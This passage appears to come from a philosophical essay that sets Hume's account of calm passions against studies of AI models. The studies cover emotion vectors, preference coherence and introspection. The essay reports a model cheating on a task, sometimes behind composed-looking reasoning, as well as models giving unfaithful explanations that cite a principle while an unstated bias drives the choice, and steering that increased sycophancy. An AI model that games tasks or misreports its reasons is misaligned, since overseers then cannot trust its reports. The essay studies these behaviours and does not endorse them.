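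The researchers strengthened or weakened one vector at a time while the model worked. The table gives the approximate share of attempts in which the model cheated.

| Emotion vector | Cheating when weakened | Cheating when strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | 5% | 70% |
| "Calm" | 65% | 10% |

The model cheated on the list task 30 per cent of the time without interference. A small push towards "desperate" or away from "calm" made it cheat every time, and an equal push the other way stopped the cheating.

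When the researchers weakened "calm", the model's writing became agitated. It wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and considered in capitals whether it was supposed to cheat. When they strengthened "desperate", it could cheat just as readily with no visible sign of emotion. Its reasoning "read as composed and methodical", according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026).

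Anyone who read only that reasoning would probably have thought the model had reasoned its way to a clever shortcut. We know this explanation is incomplete because when the researchers changed the vector, the cheating changed too. Hume had no such evidence about the student, since he could not strengthen or weaken her desire to pass and watch what she did.

But the model's desperation is not a calm passion. For Hume, "calm" and "violent" describe how a passion feels, and Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything. Hume's calm passions are also often settled principles of action, whereas the researchers found no emotional state that lasted through a conversation. The emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next piece of text, and they respond to the emotions of a user or a fictional character as well as those of the assistant that the model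 plays. The researchers trained another detector to look for a lasting state, but it responded to ordinary documents with little emotional content, and they did not trust it.

Even if the model did feel desperate, its composed writing would not make the desperation calm. A man who keeps his voice steady during a robbery may be terrified, and Hume would call his fear violent. The "calm" vector is not a calm passion either, because it represents the idea of calmness, not a quiet desire for something. Strengthening the vector reduced cheating, which may sound like strength of mind, but it also made the model more likely to agree with users when it should have disagreed.

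### How settled are a model's preferences?

The preferences a model acquires in training resemble calm passions more closely. Like the wine importer's desire for riches, they could guide many choices without any outward sign of emotion. The resemblance depends on how settled the preferences are, and researchers disagree about this.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that language models' choices between hypothetical outcomes fit a consistent ranking, and that the fit was better in more capable models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Models were more likely to choose the shorter of two versions of a task when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking.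 More capable models had fewer circular preferences, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

The researchers could not trace many of these preferences to anything the developers were training for. A company that sells AI to do dull work has no obvious reason to train it to dislike dull work. So a model may acquire a preference that nobody intended, just as the importer may not remember how he came to care about money. Wang and colleagues use "preference" only to mean a disposition to choose, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

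Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found less consistency with a stricter test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. A model with coherent preferences should never choose an outcome less often because it has improved. On average, the models met this standard in 59.5 per cent of the comparisons, and larger models were not reliably better. The test is severe, since one small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure, and the models did generally choose the more attractive versions more often.

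A model's preferences also depend on its task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices within different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad order of preference between kinds of outcome stayed the same, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise found that models' economic choices were largely consistent but could be affected by an option's position in the list.

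Hume would not expect perfect consistency from a creature with passions, since he thought people's choices vary with mood and circumstances. Still, these results should make the haulage manager cautious. The system's preference for saving fuel may look settled because he has only asked it to plan routes. If he asked it to draft a letter to customers about late deliveries, it might favour punctuality instead.

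### Finding desires in calculation

Consistent choices are also weak evidence that a machine wants anything. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied models whose choices went in circles. Asked whom a runaway car should kill, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but then chose the old woman over the athlete. The researchers found that a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted such choices better than a single ranking with random errors.

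Finding several rankings in a model's moral choices does not show that the choices came from competing desires, like the student's desires for the party and the test. Chawla and colleagues also asked some of the same models which of two cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Several rankings often fitted those answers better than a single ranking did, though a model that ranks Chicago above Houston in population is not expressing a desire for Chicago to be larger. The researchers say they mean only that models behave *as if* they had competing preferences.

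Sinhababu's tests for desire look for other signs, such as pleasure at the prospect of getting what one wants. Sofroniew and colleagues found something that looks similar in Claude. When they offered it choices between 64 activities, it tended to choose those that activated its "blissful" vector, and strengthening that vector on an activity made the model choose it more often. This is better evidence than a ranking alone, because it identifies something inside the model that influences many choices. But the vector represents the concept of bliss, so the finding shows that the concept affects the model's choices and leaves open whether the model takes any pleasure in them.

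### Can a model say what influenced it?

People often misreport what influenced their choices, and the haulage system may make the same mistake when it says that reason favours saving fuel. Experimenters can check a model's reports more easily than a person's, because they can give the model preferences and see whether it describes them correctly.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to make choices for 100 characters, for example picking a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character had a random weight for each of five features, such as noise and price. The training examples included the choices but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers then asked the model how much each feature mattered.

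Early in training, the model's choices followed the intended weights well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports matched its own choices poorly, at 0.25. Later these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report. The researchers also found that models which reported accurately used more similar parts of their network for choosing and reporting.

The early stage is the closest parallel here to the student's unnoticed desire, because the model acted on preferences that it could not yet describe. The parallel is only partial, though. The model reported the wrong weights but did not attribute its choices to reason, and the preferences belonged to invented characters.

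Other work shows that models can do better. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained two models to report how much weight they gave each factor in their choices. The training made their reports more accurate for choices that the experimenters had not shaped, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. For one model, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models trained to take risks called themselves risk-seeking when asked.

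Models also explain particular decisions, and these explanations are useful but sometimes badly wrong. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted how each one would answer a slightly different question, with or without reading its explanation. The explanations eliminated 11 to 37 per cent of wrong predictions, but in 5 to 15 per cent of cases the explanation misled every model that used it.

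In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a car should do if going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. A preference for sparing women would explain both answers, but the principle explains only the first.

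This example comes closer to Hume's mistake, because the model cited a general principle but its choices suggest an unstated preference. Claude Opus 4.5 gave similarly misleading explanations on the same question. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) says that models often write convincing justifications for decisions driven by hidden biases.

It does not follow that the model misread itself, as Hume thinks the student does, because that would require some view of its own mind. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that researchers have not yet shown that models inspect their own internal states. They repeated tests that others had taken as evidence of introspection and found that simple programs with access only to the input did as well as the models. Even a model that reports its trained preferences accurately may be drawing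 on stored knowledge about itself. So GPT-5.2 may have produced a plausible justification without looking for the cause of its choice.

### What calm conduct leaves open

This doesn't show that reason plays no part in setting a machine's goals. We should expect calmness from a system with a quiet trained preference, but also from one that judged its goal worth pursuing. So a follower of Hume can no more infer from calmness that reason is absent than the haulage manager can infer that it is present.

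The fact that the preference came from training doesn't settle the matter either. Children learn arithmetic by training, and they can still see that a proof is valid. The system might have learned to favour saving fuel and also be right that the arguments support it. To find out, the manager has to examine the arguments and then check whether they affect what the system does.

Ajayi and colleagues provide some evidence that reasoning makes a difference. When they let GPT-5.4 reason before choosing, the share of comparisons that met their standard rose from 41.3 to 58.6 per cent, and in its smallest version it rose from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent. A rationalist can say that reasoning brought order to the models' values, while a Humean can say that it helped them apply the preferences they already had, as thinking about the consequences of failing helps the student act on her desire to pass. However,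 another model, GLM-4.5, became less consistent when it reasoned.

A better test would use an argument for a new goal. Suppose the manager persuades the system that late deliveries harm customers, and it begins to choose faster routes. The rationalist will say that reason gave it a new aim. Hume will say that it already had a broader aim, such as serving the firm's customers, and learned how to achieve it. Nobody could remove the desires of the bookkeeper who would not save and leave her judgment intact, but researchers might come closer to doing this with a machine. They could train one copy to care about customers and another to be indifferent to them, then give both the same argument. If the indifferent copy accepted the argument and changed its routes, Hume's followers would have to find some other preference that explained the change.
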